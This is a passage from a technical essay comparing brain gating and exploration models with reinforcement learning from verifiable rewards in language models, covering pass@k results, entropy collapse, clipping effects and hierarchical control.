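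Their example has two thought states and a row of ten positions, with the goal at the right-hand end. The policy always moves left in τ₀ and always moves right in τ₁. Let γ be 0.9 and the reward for reaching the goal be 1. Five moves from the goal, the policy has a value of 0 in τ₀ and 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, in τ₁. Moving right once in τ₀ has a value of 0, because the old policy would then move left again. Switching to τ₁ has a value of 0.9 × 0.66, or about 0.59, so the first round of policy improvement selects that thought.

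After four rounds, the learner goes straight to the goal from nearby positions but still thinks first when it is further away. After ten rounds, it no longer thinks at any position. The direct behaviour spreads outwards from the goal because moving right in τ₀ becomes the best choice at a position once the policy moves right without thinking at the next one.

The last stage of the example may never arrive in a language model, whose limited depth means that long calculations still need written steps.

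Policy iteration also evaluates every action, including ones the learner has never tried. Hanna and Corrado derive a further condition for a learner that has to find rewards by sampling, in tasks with a single goal. Thinking lowers their bound on the difficulty of exploration if p_c · p₁ > p₀, where p_c is the probability of taking the thought, p₁ the probability of reaching the goal after it, and p₀ the probability of reaching the goal without it. If p₀ is 1 per cent and p₁ is 50 per cent, the starting policy has to take the thought more than 2 per cent of the time.

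They also tested the idea in a small grid. They first trained a transformer by imitation to walk to the bottom right corner after the symbol A and to the top left corner after the symbol B. They then trained it with REINFORCE, rewarding it for visiting the two corners in that order, a task it had not practised. An agent that could write A and B learned much faster than one that could not, and agents without pretraining learned nothing. The successful agent wrote A, walked to the first corner, wrote B and walked to the second. It had learned to combine two old skills in a new way, which shows how hard it is to separate selection from discovery.

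### What the base model solves in 256 attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The table follows Qwen2.5-7B through GRPO training on 2,000 competition problems, showing the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and at least once in 256 attempts.

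| Training steps | Training problems, k = 1 | Training problems, k = 256 | New problems, k = 1 | New problems, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On AIME 2024, the same base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version that other researchers had trained with GRPO solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a set of about 50 programming problems, a trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved all but one of those.

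Lucky guesses could inflate these scores in mathematics, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's chains of thought for the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it solved. For 24 of them, at least one chain was correct. They also tested a model of similar size trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. It scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts, so the base network could do more than RLVR had brought out.

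A more recent test on easier problems fits this pattern. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token and got right after training. The untrained model solved all of them within 64 randomly sampled attempts.

However, pass@k is a blunt measure of what a model can do. For a problem with success rate p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 256 attempts, this is over 99 per cent whether p is 2 per cent or 90 per cent, so the measure hides most of the improvement that a user would notice. It can also miss abilities that a model has, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77 per cent chance of failing all 256.

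### Borrowing 4 per cent of the tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a response where the improvement from RL lies. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and a version that they had trained with GRPO. At every step, their program gives both models the same text and compares their most likely next tokens. If the tokens match, the program samples from the base model. They differ at about 4 per cent of positions, where the program uses the trained model's choice.

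The table shows the results on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each.

| Method | Correct in one attempt (%) | Share of the gain recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 0 |
| Base model, sharpened at selected positions | 9.8 | None |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35 |
| The same, with the base model's likeliest token wherever the two differ | 14.7 | 51 |
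| Trained model's token wherever the two differ | 18.4 | 90.5 |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 100 |

The opening word "Alright" alone accounts for a third of the gain. The trained model usually begins with it, and it seems to lead the base model to work more productively. The later borrowed tokens add another 5.2 percentage points.

The failure of sharpening helps clarify the debate because people often use the word to mean RLVR itself. Zhang and colleagues tried power sampling, which raises the probability of each whole response to the fourth power and rescales the results. Two responses with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent would move to about 84 and 16 per cent, whichever was correct. RLVR instead favours the response that earned reward, even if it was less likely. On the easier MATH-500 problems, where the base model is usually right, power sampling recovered 18 to 27 per cent of the gain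 for three pairs of models. On AIME it also made more responses end in repetition or without an answer, and these technical problems may explain part of its failure there.

The four per cent of tokens that were replaced comes to about 250 in an average response, and each replacement changes the text that the base model continues from. Responses became almost twice as long as the base model's own. In the successful responses that Zhang and colleagues examined in detail, three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary content words, and only a few were words such as "Wait". Forcing the base model to write "Wait" by a fixed rule cut its accuracy to 4.5 per cent. The trained model evidently contributes the choice of which word to use at each point, which a list of useful words cannot replace.

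With 256 attempts, the mixed system solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 61.4 per cent for the trained model and 61.6 per cent for the base model. Only its lead over the trained model was statistically significant. The mixed system also had the advantage of running two models at every step. Still, the result shows that a system can have most of the accuracy from RLVR without the trained model's loss of coverage. Zhang and colleagues caution that it does not show whether RLVR created any reasoning that the base model could not produce.

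### Old skills at the right time

Gating models predict that reward mainly teaches when to use content the cortex already provides. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested a similar idea in language models. They grouped a reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each type, they found a direction in the base model's internal activity that, when added, pushes the base model towards that kind of step. In their combined system, the base model writes all the text, and the reasoning model's activity determines which direction to add and when.

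This system recovered about 76 per cent of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model for four models trained by reinforcement learning, while intervening on 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. It recovered only 11 per cent for four models that had learned from another model's written reasoning. Choosing the type of step at random cut recovery from about 77 per cent to between 20 and 28 per cent for two of the models trained by reinforcement learning.

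The result was weaker than the average on harder problems. On MATH-500, the system recovered 50 per cent of the gap for the 7-billion-parameter model and 60 per cent for the largest. The directions also came from training the base model to predict the reasoning model's next tokens, so they may contain some of what the reasoning model had learned. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their low figure for imitation could be due to a weakness of the method.

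A pretrained model may have an internal direction for a behaviour that does not yet produce that behaviour. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found nearly the same direction for backtracking in a base model and a reasoning model. Adding it to the reasoning model's activations made that model backtrack, but adding it to the base model's did not. In that case, training had to connect an existing representation to a new behaviour, so it did more than choose when to let a finished proposal through.

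### Evidence that training adds something

A model can become able to solve a problem without learning any new steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes this to the way errors compound. If a solution takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 70 per cent of the time, it succeeds in 0.08 per cent of attempts and would probably fail all 256 attempts in a pass@256 test. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95 per cent, it succeeds in 36 per cent of attempts. By that test it has gained a new ability, although it could already perform each step.

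Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found gains that the overall pass@256 score does not show. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some of these became solvable during training, but more that had been solvable no longer were. Some changes in both directions would occur by chance, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 23 per cent chance of solving it at least once in a new set of 256.

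Chen and colleagues' second experiment is harder to attribute to chance. Updating the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's score on difficult benchmarks, while updating only on problems with more successes tended to lower it. They conclude that the usual decline comes from continuing to train on problems the model can already solve, so it does not prove that RLVR teaches nothing new.

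Longer training may also matter. Zhang and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 paper in whose title Liu and colleagues claim that prolonged reinforcement learning expands reasoning boundaries. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* concludes more modestly that short training mainly improves the form of the response, while sustained training adds a small gain in reasoning. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), 13 internal features linked to reasoning had no measurable role early in training and a significant one by the end. A feature can gain a role without being new to the network, as the backtracking result suggests, so this finding is compatible with either view.

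New tasks let researchers control what a model knows before reinforcement learning. *Select and Improve* (2026) used artificial arithmetic problems, some suited to forward reasoning and others to backward reasoning. One model first learned from examples of forward reasoning only, another from backward reasoning only, and a third from both. Reinforcement learning helped the first two extend their strategy to longer problems, but their accuracy on these levelled off at about 60 and 50 per cent, and they barely improved on problems suited to the strategy they had not learned. The third model learned to choose between the two strategies and did better.

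This is the clearest evidence for selection, because the experimenters knew which strategies each model had learned. It also shows that selection and improvement can occur together, since both single-strategy models learned to handle longer problems. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) describes a similar division in earlier work, where experiments suggest that RLVR can teach a model to combine old skills, but it remains unclear how far it can teach completely new ones.

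Almost all of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and much of it from the Qwen family. It doesn't settle what much longer training does to the largest models.

### A separate selector and a proposer that changes

In the brain models, the striatum selects among proposals from the cortex, and the two regions learn by different rules. In PBWM, dopamine trains the selector, while the cortex learns mainly by correcting errors and by strengthening connections between neurons that fire together. Information that the gate has learned to block can therefore remain available in the cortex. In RLVR, the same parameters propose a token and set its probability, so each update that favours one solution also changes the parameters that generate all the others.

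This difference should matter most when the reward changes. Suppose a learner has two ways of solving a problem, and reward favours the first for a long time before switching to the second. If the cortex still proposes the second solution, a separate selector only has to learn to let it through. A language model may by then write the second solution so rarely that it never appears in a group of eight rollouts, which leaves training with no successful use of it to reinforce.

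One would expect a system that alters its own proposals to lose coverage, as in Yue and colleagues' results. The mixed system of Zhang and colleagues is closer to the brain's arrangement, because it leaves the base model intact and overrides it at a few positions. But the trained model determines when to replace a token and also supplies the replacement, so the system is not a pure gate. When the program used the base model's most likely token at those positions instead, most of the benefit from the later choices disappeared.

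One reply is that the cortex's proposals also change, because the cortex learns from the actions that the basal ganglia select. When the striatum repeatedly releases the same response to the same situation, the cortical neurons for the situation and the response fire together, and their direct connections can grow stronger. In 2007 the psychologists Ashby, Ennis and Spiering built this idea into a model of how categorisation becomes automatic. Dopamine also reaches the prefrontal cortex. After enough practice, reward will therefore have changed what the cortex proposes, as it changes what a language model proposes, though more slowly and less directly.

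The division of labour may also be wrong for some tasks. In *Compressed Cortical Input Separates Control from Dynamics in Striatum*, Kumar, Le Cauchois and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train both parts of a network, one cortical and one striatal, connected by a narrow, noisy channel. The cortical part came to send simple control signals, and the striatal part generated the detailed sequence of activity over time. This almost reverses the roles of proposer and selector. The network simulates timing and movement in the dorsolateral striatum, so the result may not apply to working memory.

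These replies weaken the contrast but don't remove it. Even if the cortex eventually learns from selected actions, the brain's selector learns faster than its proposer, whereas RLVR changes both at once. An experimenter could imitate the brain's arrangement by freezing a base model, having it propose several next sentences, and using reward to train only a small network that chooses among them. Gating models predict that this system would adapt faster than an ordinary RLVR model after the reward switched to a neglected method. If it didn't, separating the selector from the proposer would lack the advantage those models imply.

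### Can reward teach a thought that never occurs?

Both accounts predict that reward cannot reinforce a thought that is never proposed. Language models give every token some probability, however small, so the prediction hardly applies to them literally, but in practice the number of attempts limits what reward can reinforce. Chen and colleagues trained for 20 passes through the problems with eight rollouts per problem in each pass, for a total of 160 attempts per problem. A solution with a constant probability of one in 10,000 per attempt would have appeared in only 1.6 per cent of such sets of 160 attempts.

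The prediction holds best for whole strategies. The models in *Select and Improve* did not learn the strategy that was missing from their examples, and the small model on Yu and colleagues' hardest tasks learned to reason usefully in text only after seeing worked examples. The prediction fails for complete solutions, because a learner can improve the steps separately and then combine them. The agent in the grid had never practised going to one corner and then the other, but it could already do each half.

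Training on failures can also get around the limit. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with all-failed groups, the updates came only from rollouts with wrong solutions, yet penalising these made some correct solutions more likely. This effect depends on the prior, so the starting proposals mattered even when reward never directly reinforced one.

This agreement between brains and language models only weakly supports the striatal account, because any trial-and-error learner has the same limit. Animal trainers deal with it by first rewarding rough approximations to the behaviour they want, a method called shaping. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the related claim that a suitable sequence of training problems can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

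More specifically, the brain models predict that proposals should survive when the selector stops choosing them. Under standard RLVR they often don't, as the falling pass@256 scores show. But shared parameters do not make this loss inevitable. Chen and colleagues developed a method that gives most weight to problems the model rarely solves and skips those it solves often. On four benchmarks, its pass@256 scores matched or exceeded the base model's, while single-attempt accuracy rose by 2.5 to 12.7 percentage points. On two of the four, GRPO raised single-attempt accuracy by at least a point more, so preserving the alternatives meant giving up some of that gain.

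## Control of exploration and loss of entropy

Every trial-and-error learner has to divide its attempts between the option that has worked best so far and others that might work better. Brains seem to adjust this division as they learn. In RLVR, it depends mostly on the model's next-token probabilities, which training tends to concentrate on fewer tokens. A solution that training has made rare can become common again only if the model still samples it occasionally.

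### Random and directed exploration in the brain

A common model of choice gives option i the probability

p_i = exp(β(Q_i + φσ_i)) / Σ_j exp(β(Q_j + φσ_j))

Q_i is the learner's estimate of option i's value, and σ_i is the learner's uncertainty about that estimate. As in OpAL, β sets how strongly the learner favours the option that looks best. φ sets how much uncertainty adds to an option's appeal.

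Suppose a learner values one option at 0.6 and another at 0.5. If φ is zero, it picks the first option 88 per cent of the time when β is 20 and 62 per cent of the time when β is 5. Lowering β produces random exploration, which spreads choices over all options, however well the learner knows them. Now suppose the learner is fairly sure of the first value (σ = 0.05) but not of the second (σ = 0.2). With β at 20 and φ at 1, it picks the second option 73 per cent of the time. This is directed exploration, because it favours the option the learner knows less about.

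People explore in both ways. In *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014) had participants choose between two slot machines. Each game began with four forced plays, either two on each machine or three on one and one on the other. Participants then had one free choice or six. Information gained from a choice is useful only if more choices follow, so a learner that regulates its exploration should explore more when it has six choices left. On the first free choice of six-choice games, participants picked the less familiar machine more often than in one-choice games. When both machines were equally familiar, they also picked the one with the lower average payout more often.

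It is less clear which brain signals control this behaviour. Many models link β to tonic dopamine, the background level on which bursts and dips occur. When Cinotti and colleagues (2019) blocked dopamine receptors in rats that were choosing between levers with changing payoffs, the rats chose more randomly but learned equally fast, which fits a lower β. Chakroun and colleagues (2020) gave 31 men a dopamine precursor, a dopamine blocker and a placebo in separate sessions of a similar task. The precursor reduced directed exploration and left random exploration unchanged. Dopamine affects exploration, but the two studies found effects on different kinds.

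The locus coeruleus, a small brainstem nucleus, releases noradrenaline throughout the cortex. Noradrenaline may control neural gain, which is how steeply a neuron's output rises with its input. Aston-Jones and Cohen proposed in 2005 that brief bursts of noradrenaline raise gain at the moment of a decision and help the animal exploit its current task. In their theory, a high background level raises gain indiscriminately, so distractions have more influence and the animal tries other things. The background level should rise when the task stops being rewarding.

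Tervo and colleagues (2014) found causal evidence in rats playing against a computer that tried to predict their choices. When the rats could not outwit the computer, they began to choose almost at random and ignored which choices had been rewarded. The researchers could switch rats between random and strategic play by manipulating the input from the locus coeruleus to the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region. The human evidence is weaker. Warren and colleagues (2017) gave 22 people a drug that raises noradrenaline and tested them on a gambling task that measures both kinds of exploration. The drug affected random exploration, as the theory predicts, but decreased it instead of increasing it.

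### How success narrows the policy

A language model's policy entropy is the entropy of its next-token probabilities, averaged over the positions in the text it writes. If four possible next steps have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.28 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If the probabilities are 0.85, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, it is 0.54 nats. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of options, which is 3.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second. If eight rollouts reach this point, the chance that at least one takes the least likely step is 57 per cent in the first case and 8 per cent in the second.

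Suppose that, in the first case, the steps with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 always lead to a correct answer and the other two never do. Both successful steps earn the same advantage, but the model takes the more likely one four times as often, so its score rises four times as fast on average. If the average update is applied in small increments until the success rate reaches 90 per cent, the probabilities of the two successful steps are 84 and 6 per cent, and entropy has fallen to 0.61. Their ratio is now fourteen to one, whereas the ideal selector would have kept it at four to one. The gap keeps growing because the rarer step appears in fewer groups of rollouts and so is reinforced less often.

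Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trace the change in entropy to a covariance:

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π, Δz)

Here π is a token's probability and Δz is the change in its score. Entropy falls when an update favours likely tokens and rises when it favours unlikely ones. A pretrained model's likely tokens lead to success more often than its unlikely ones, so the covariance is usually positive and entropy usually falls.

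The upper clipping limit in GRPO also reduces entropy. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, and clipping limits how far they move each token's probability. It compares the token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote it, and stops moving it further in the same direction once the ratio passes a limit, usually 1.2 for increases and 0.8 for decreases. A token in a successful rollout can therefore rise from 50 per cent to 60 before its updates stop, but one that starts at 1 per cent can rise only to 1.2. Rare tokens also reach the limits more often. The upper limit therefore mostly blocks increases for rare tokens in successful rollouts, which would have raised entropy, while the lower limit mostly blocks decreases for rare tokens in failed rollouts, which keeps entropy up.

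*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives both effects and finds that the upper limit has the larger one at standard settings, so clipping lowers entropy overall. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with random rewards. Because these rewards carry no information about success, part of the loss of entropy is a side effect of the algorithm.

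### Is entropy the price of reward?

Cui and colleagues trained eleven models from four families and fitted their test scores R with one equation:

R = −a·e^H + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data, but barely on the training algorithm. The maximum score is b − a, which the model reaches when entropy is zero. In the four-step example, a fall in entropy from 1.28 to 0.54 would raise the score by 1.9a, and a further fall to zero would add only 0.7a. Cui and colleagues report that in real runs, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the improvement in score came in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training. An equation fitted to the first 36 steps predicted scores over the next 200 with an error of about one percentage point.

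The fit describes runs without entropy control, and it doesn't prove that a model must lose entropy to improve. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) held a model's entropy near its starting value, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended higher than in an unregulated run. Across their training runs, the correlation between entropy and single-attempt accuracy ranged from +0.63 on an instruction-following test to −0.89 on programming problems.

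In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) compared six training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The methods' order by entropy did not match their order by accuracy. GTPO lost nearly all its entropy early, yet its models still solved 61 and 71 per cent of MATH500 problems. These results come from a single random seed, so small differences between methods mean little.

Researchers also disagree about the covariance estimate. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, found that Cui and colleagues' estimate barely correlated with measured changes in entropy, while their own, which also accounts for the entropy at each position, had a correlation of about 0.4. Yet when Yu, Li and Wu calculated the covariance over the whole vocabulary, it predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between checkpoints in 95.5 per cent of cases.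 The principle may be sound even if the simplified estimate is too crude to predict the size of each change.

Entropy does not distinguish useful variety from confusion. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) points out that a model can keep its entropy high by choosing randomly among plausible tokens that all lead to invalid reasoning. Yu, Li and Wu found higher token entropy in failed responses than in successful ones. Low entropy does not guarantee success either, since confident wrong answers made up 45.5 per cent of the rollouts in *MGE-PO* (2026) before training and 37.2 per cent after GRPO. Yet *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that rewarding low entropy, without supplying correct answers, improved reasoning.

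### What speeds up the loss

Jin and colleagues identified three influences on entropy by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B under different conditions:

- **Clipping.** Raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 prevented the collapse and left entropy at 0.54, compared with 0.018 at the standard setting.
- **Repeated updates.** With one update per batch of rollouts, entropy was 0.118. With two it was 0.023, and with four 0.018. Later updates are off-policy, because they use text from a slightly older version of the model. They raised training reward but added less than a percentage point on new mathematics problems. With the looser limit, more updates made entropy rise faster, so they amplify whichever trend is under way.
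- **Data diversity.** Smaller and more uniform sets of problems generally led to lower entropy. Yet a model trained on about 600 problems performed about as well as one trained on 17,000.

Verma (2026) describes an entropy collapse in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching for information, and in the first version entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The rollouts in each group became alike and earned similar rewards, so the advantages shrank and learning stalled. The run didn't crash, and more training only reinforced the same behavior.

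The next two versions added a fixed reward for entropy. A small bonus did not stop the collapse, and a large one made the text incoherent. Looser clipping only delayed the collapse. The fifth version also limited updates on selected tokens, and its entropy settled near 0.73 before drifting towards 0.64 by step 750. Between steps 500 and 750, accuracy on two sets of questions rose by 8.4 and 5.6 points, so accuracy can improve while entropy slowly declines. This is one practitioner's experience with one agent, and Verma interpolated the published curves between logged points.

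### Remedies with fixed and adjustable settings

An entropy bonus adds αH to the training objective, where H is entropy and α sets the bonus's weight. Verma attributes the two failures to a fixed α, which keeps the upward push on entropy constant while the downward pressure varies. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) also saw entropy explode when they added an entropy term to GRPO in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*. An adaptive version turns the bonus on only when entropy falls below a threshold, and strengthens it while entropy stays below that threshold.

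A penalty for diverging from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, discourages large changes to any of the trained model's next-token probabilities. It therefore preserves bad habits as well as good ones. Cui and colleagues found both this penalty and a standard entropy bonus ineffective.

They instead act on the few tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov removes some of these tokens from the update, and KL-Cov penalises large changes to their probabilities. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) lists settings in which KL-Cov affects 0.02 per cent of tokens. Both methods select tokens again in each batch, but the share of tokens and the strength of the intervention stay fixed. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the instructions that Cui and colleagues published with their code, reports that KL-Cov raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 38.6 to 40.6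 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter one.

Jin and colleagues compared many of these remedies on one model. The table gives average percentages for five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Setting | Entropy | Correct in one attempt | Solved in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, four updates per batch | None | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | Fixed | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
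| Looser upper clipping | Fixed | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Clip-Cov | Fixed share of tokens | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 |
| KL-Cov | Fixed share of tokens | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 |
| Larger advantages for uncertain tokens | Fixed | 0.017 | 45.5 | 71.0 |
| Entropy bonus, threshold 0.37 | Reacts to entropy | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 |
| Weight on successes, threshold 0.2 | Reacts to entropy | 0.187 | 45.7 | 73.2 |

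The last method gives successes less weight when entropy is below 0.2 and more when it is above. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) proposed giving larger advantages to uncertain tokens to encourage exploration, but this left entropy as low as GRPO did. Hao and colleagues explain that updates to uncertain tokens change entropy most, so enlarging them speeds up a decline already under way. Their method, STEER, estimates how much each update will change entropy and gives less weight to those that would change it too much.

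Developers can also raise a model's entropy before reinforcement learning begins. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model towards correct solutions to which it had assigned low probability, and away from wrong ones to which it had assigned high probability. After RLVR, it averaged 29.0 per cent on six benchmarks, compared with 22.7 per cent after conventional fine-tuning. The solutions came from a stronger model, so training on them may have taught the smaller model new methods as well as raising its entropy.

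### Regulation without a measure of ignorance

Even the adaptive remedies differ from what the brain seems to do, because they respond to entropy, which measures how varied the model's choices are rather than how much it has left to learn about them. A model that has tried two equally good phrasings thousands of times may keep using both, with an entropy of 0.69, though it has nothing more to learn from either. Another may choose one method 99 per cent of the time after a few lucky successes, which gives an entropy of only 0.06, although it has hardly tested the alternative. The σ in the choice equation would distinguish these cases, but standard GRPO has no such term and keeps no record of how often the model has tried each method.

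GRPO also lacks a signal that increases exploration when rewards decline. In one of Yu, Li and Wu's runs with Clip-Cov, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8 to 0.2 per cent within 400 steps as responses reached the length limit. Almost every rollout then failed, so most groups provided no advantage to learn from, and Clip-Cov rarely took effect. The model did not recover. Under Aston-Jones and Cohen's theory, a long run of failures should make an animal try something else. But random exploration might not have helped this model recover, because it had almost stopped giving answers in the required format. Reward can also be slow to reflect a problem. In several of Verma's failed runs, it fell about 15 steps after the number of searches per question jumped.

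Brain models predict that a learner that adapts its exploration should be less likely to settle too early on one option. This prediction partly holds, because most methods that kept entropy up in Jin and colleagues' comparison preserved more of the model's ability to solve a problem at least once in 64 attempts. On MATH500, for example, Clip-Cov scored 95.8 per cent, about the same as the untrained model's 95.6, while GRPO with four updates scored 90.8.

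Adaptation itself has not been shown to improve results. Over 64 attempts, Clip-Cov's fixed setting and GRPO with a single update per batch both did better than the two adaptive methods in the table. In single attempts, the adaptive methods led Clip-Cov by less than a point and GRPO with a single update by one to two points. There is a better case for using adaptive control to avoid the instability of a fixed entropy bonus. None of these comparisons tested whether exploration should follow uncertainty and reward history, as it does in the brain models.

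A yoked experiment could test that claim. One model would sample more randomly on problems where its recent success was falling or where it had tried few methods. A second model would get the same amounts of randomness in the same order, but on problems chosen without regard to its progress. Researchers would then count the distinct valid methods each model still used. If adaptation prevents premature commitment, the first model should keep more of them at the same accuracy. If both keep the same number, only the total amount of exploration matters.

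## Nested control loops and a single token-level policy

Trying a different method for solving a problem is a bigger decision than trying a different word, because it affects every step that follows. In some gating models, a separate circuit makes these bigger decisions and controls what the circuits below it can use. A language model makes both kinds of decision through the same next-token policy.

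### A rule about which feature matters

Frank and Badre (2011), in *Mechanisms of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Corticostriatal Circuits 1*, modelled a task in which people learn by trial and error which of three buttons to press for each of 18 pictures. Each picture combines one of three shapes, one of three orientations and a frame in one of two colours. A learner can memorise all 18 answers, but one version of the task has a rule. When the frame is red, only the shape determines the button, and when it is blue, only the orientation does. A learner who finds the rule needs only eight associations: three from shapes to buttons, three from orientations to buttons, and two from colours to the feature that matters.

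Their network has two memory regions, based on neighbouring parts of the frontal cortex. The posterior region sends its contents to the motor loop, which selects the button. The anterior region, just in front of it, influences which of those contents get through the posterior region's output gates. Once the network has learned the rule, a trial with a red frame runs as follows:

1. Input gates let the colour into the anterior region and the shape and orientation into the posterior region.
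2. The picture disappears, so the network has to respond from memory.
3. The colour red in the anterior region excites the Go neurons that open the output gate of the shape stripe. The gate of the orientation stripe stays shut.
4. Only the shape reaches the motor loop, which selects the button.
5. The outcome raises or lowers dopamine, which trains the gates of both regions as well as the choice of button.

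In step 3, red opens the gate for the whole shape stripe, whatever shape it holds. If a new shape appeared in a red frame, the network would only have to learn which button goes with it. A learner who had memorised the pictures would have to learn the answer separately for each of the three orientations.

Frank and Badre designed the network so that the anterior region influences the posterior region's gates, but they did not specify that the anterior region should keep the colour. Both regions have stripes for all three features, and the network learns from reward which feature is useful in which region.

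### Tests in networks and brain scans

That influence helped only when there was a rule to learn. Networks without the connection between the two regions did worse than intact ones on the version with the rule and just as well on the version without it. Performance also fell sharply when dopamine trained only the choice of button and not the gates. Across 25 intact networks, accuracy after 360 trials correlated at 0.86 with how strongly the learned connections favoured the correct gates.

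The model also fits brain scans that Badre and colleagues published in 2010. The anterior region was active early in both versions of the task, but its activity declined when there was no rule to find. People with more early activity there were more likely to discover the rule when there was one. The network reproduces the decline because attending to one feature causes errors when no colour reliably indicates which feature matters, and the resulting dips in dopamine train the anterior gates to stay shut. The match with the early activity is less impressive, because the designers gave the network an initial bias towards opening its gates.

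Badre and Frank (2011), in *Mechanisms of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Cortico–Striatal Circuits 2*, reanalysed the scans to test the model. They used a simpler statistical model to estimate, from each person's choices, how much that person relied on rules of this kind. They reported that activity in the anterior region and the striatum varied with this estimate and with reward prediction errors. The reanalysis makes the explanation more specific, but it uses the same participants, so it isn't a replication. The 2010 study also found no difference between the two versions in how strongly activity in the frontal cortex and striatum was linked. The scans are therefore better evidence that these regions are involved than that one loop controls another.

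The anatomy is at least compatible with such control. *Is There Evidence for a Rostral-Caudal Gradient in Fronto-Striatal Loops* reports a fibre-tracing study of the human brain in which the front of the lateral prefrontal cortex connected to both the front and the back of the striatum, whereas areas further back connected only to the back. The front regions could thus influence the loops behind them more than those loops influence the front. *Cognitive Control*, a review, reports some evidence that gating at different levels of a task involves different parts of these circuits.

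### A plan and a comma

RLVR trains one network with one kind of output. *Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026) notes that the standard procedure treats every generated token as equally important. Less probable tokens still get larger updates, but the update doesn't depend on what a token does in the reasoning. "Assume" at the start of a proof by contradiction gets the same update as a comma later in the proof if the model gave both the same probability.

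Brain models also treat plans much like other actions. *Strategic Cognitive Sequencing* assumes that actions, strategies and plans use the same types of representation and basic mechanism, possibly in parallel brain areas. In Frank and Badre's network, dopamine trains every level by the same principle, and the levels differ because of their connections.

A transformer can do something similar without such connections. In the picture task, an early layer could copy the colour red into the residual stream at the answer position. The query in a later layer could then match the shape's key but not the orientation's, so the colour would control which content the model reads. A written plan can control later steps in the same way, since it stays in the context. But the architecture doesn't require the model to work like this, and the same transformer could instead memorise all 18 answers.

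It also doesn't make the model follow a plan to the end. If a solution has ten points where the model could abandon its plan, and it continues 90 per cent of the time at each, it completes the plan in 35 per cent of attempts. A controller that chose a plan once and kept it until the task was finished would not face this risk at every step. Such a choice is called a temporally abstract action, because a single decision covers many smaller ones.

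### Levels that appear through training

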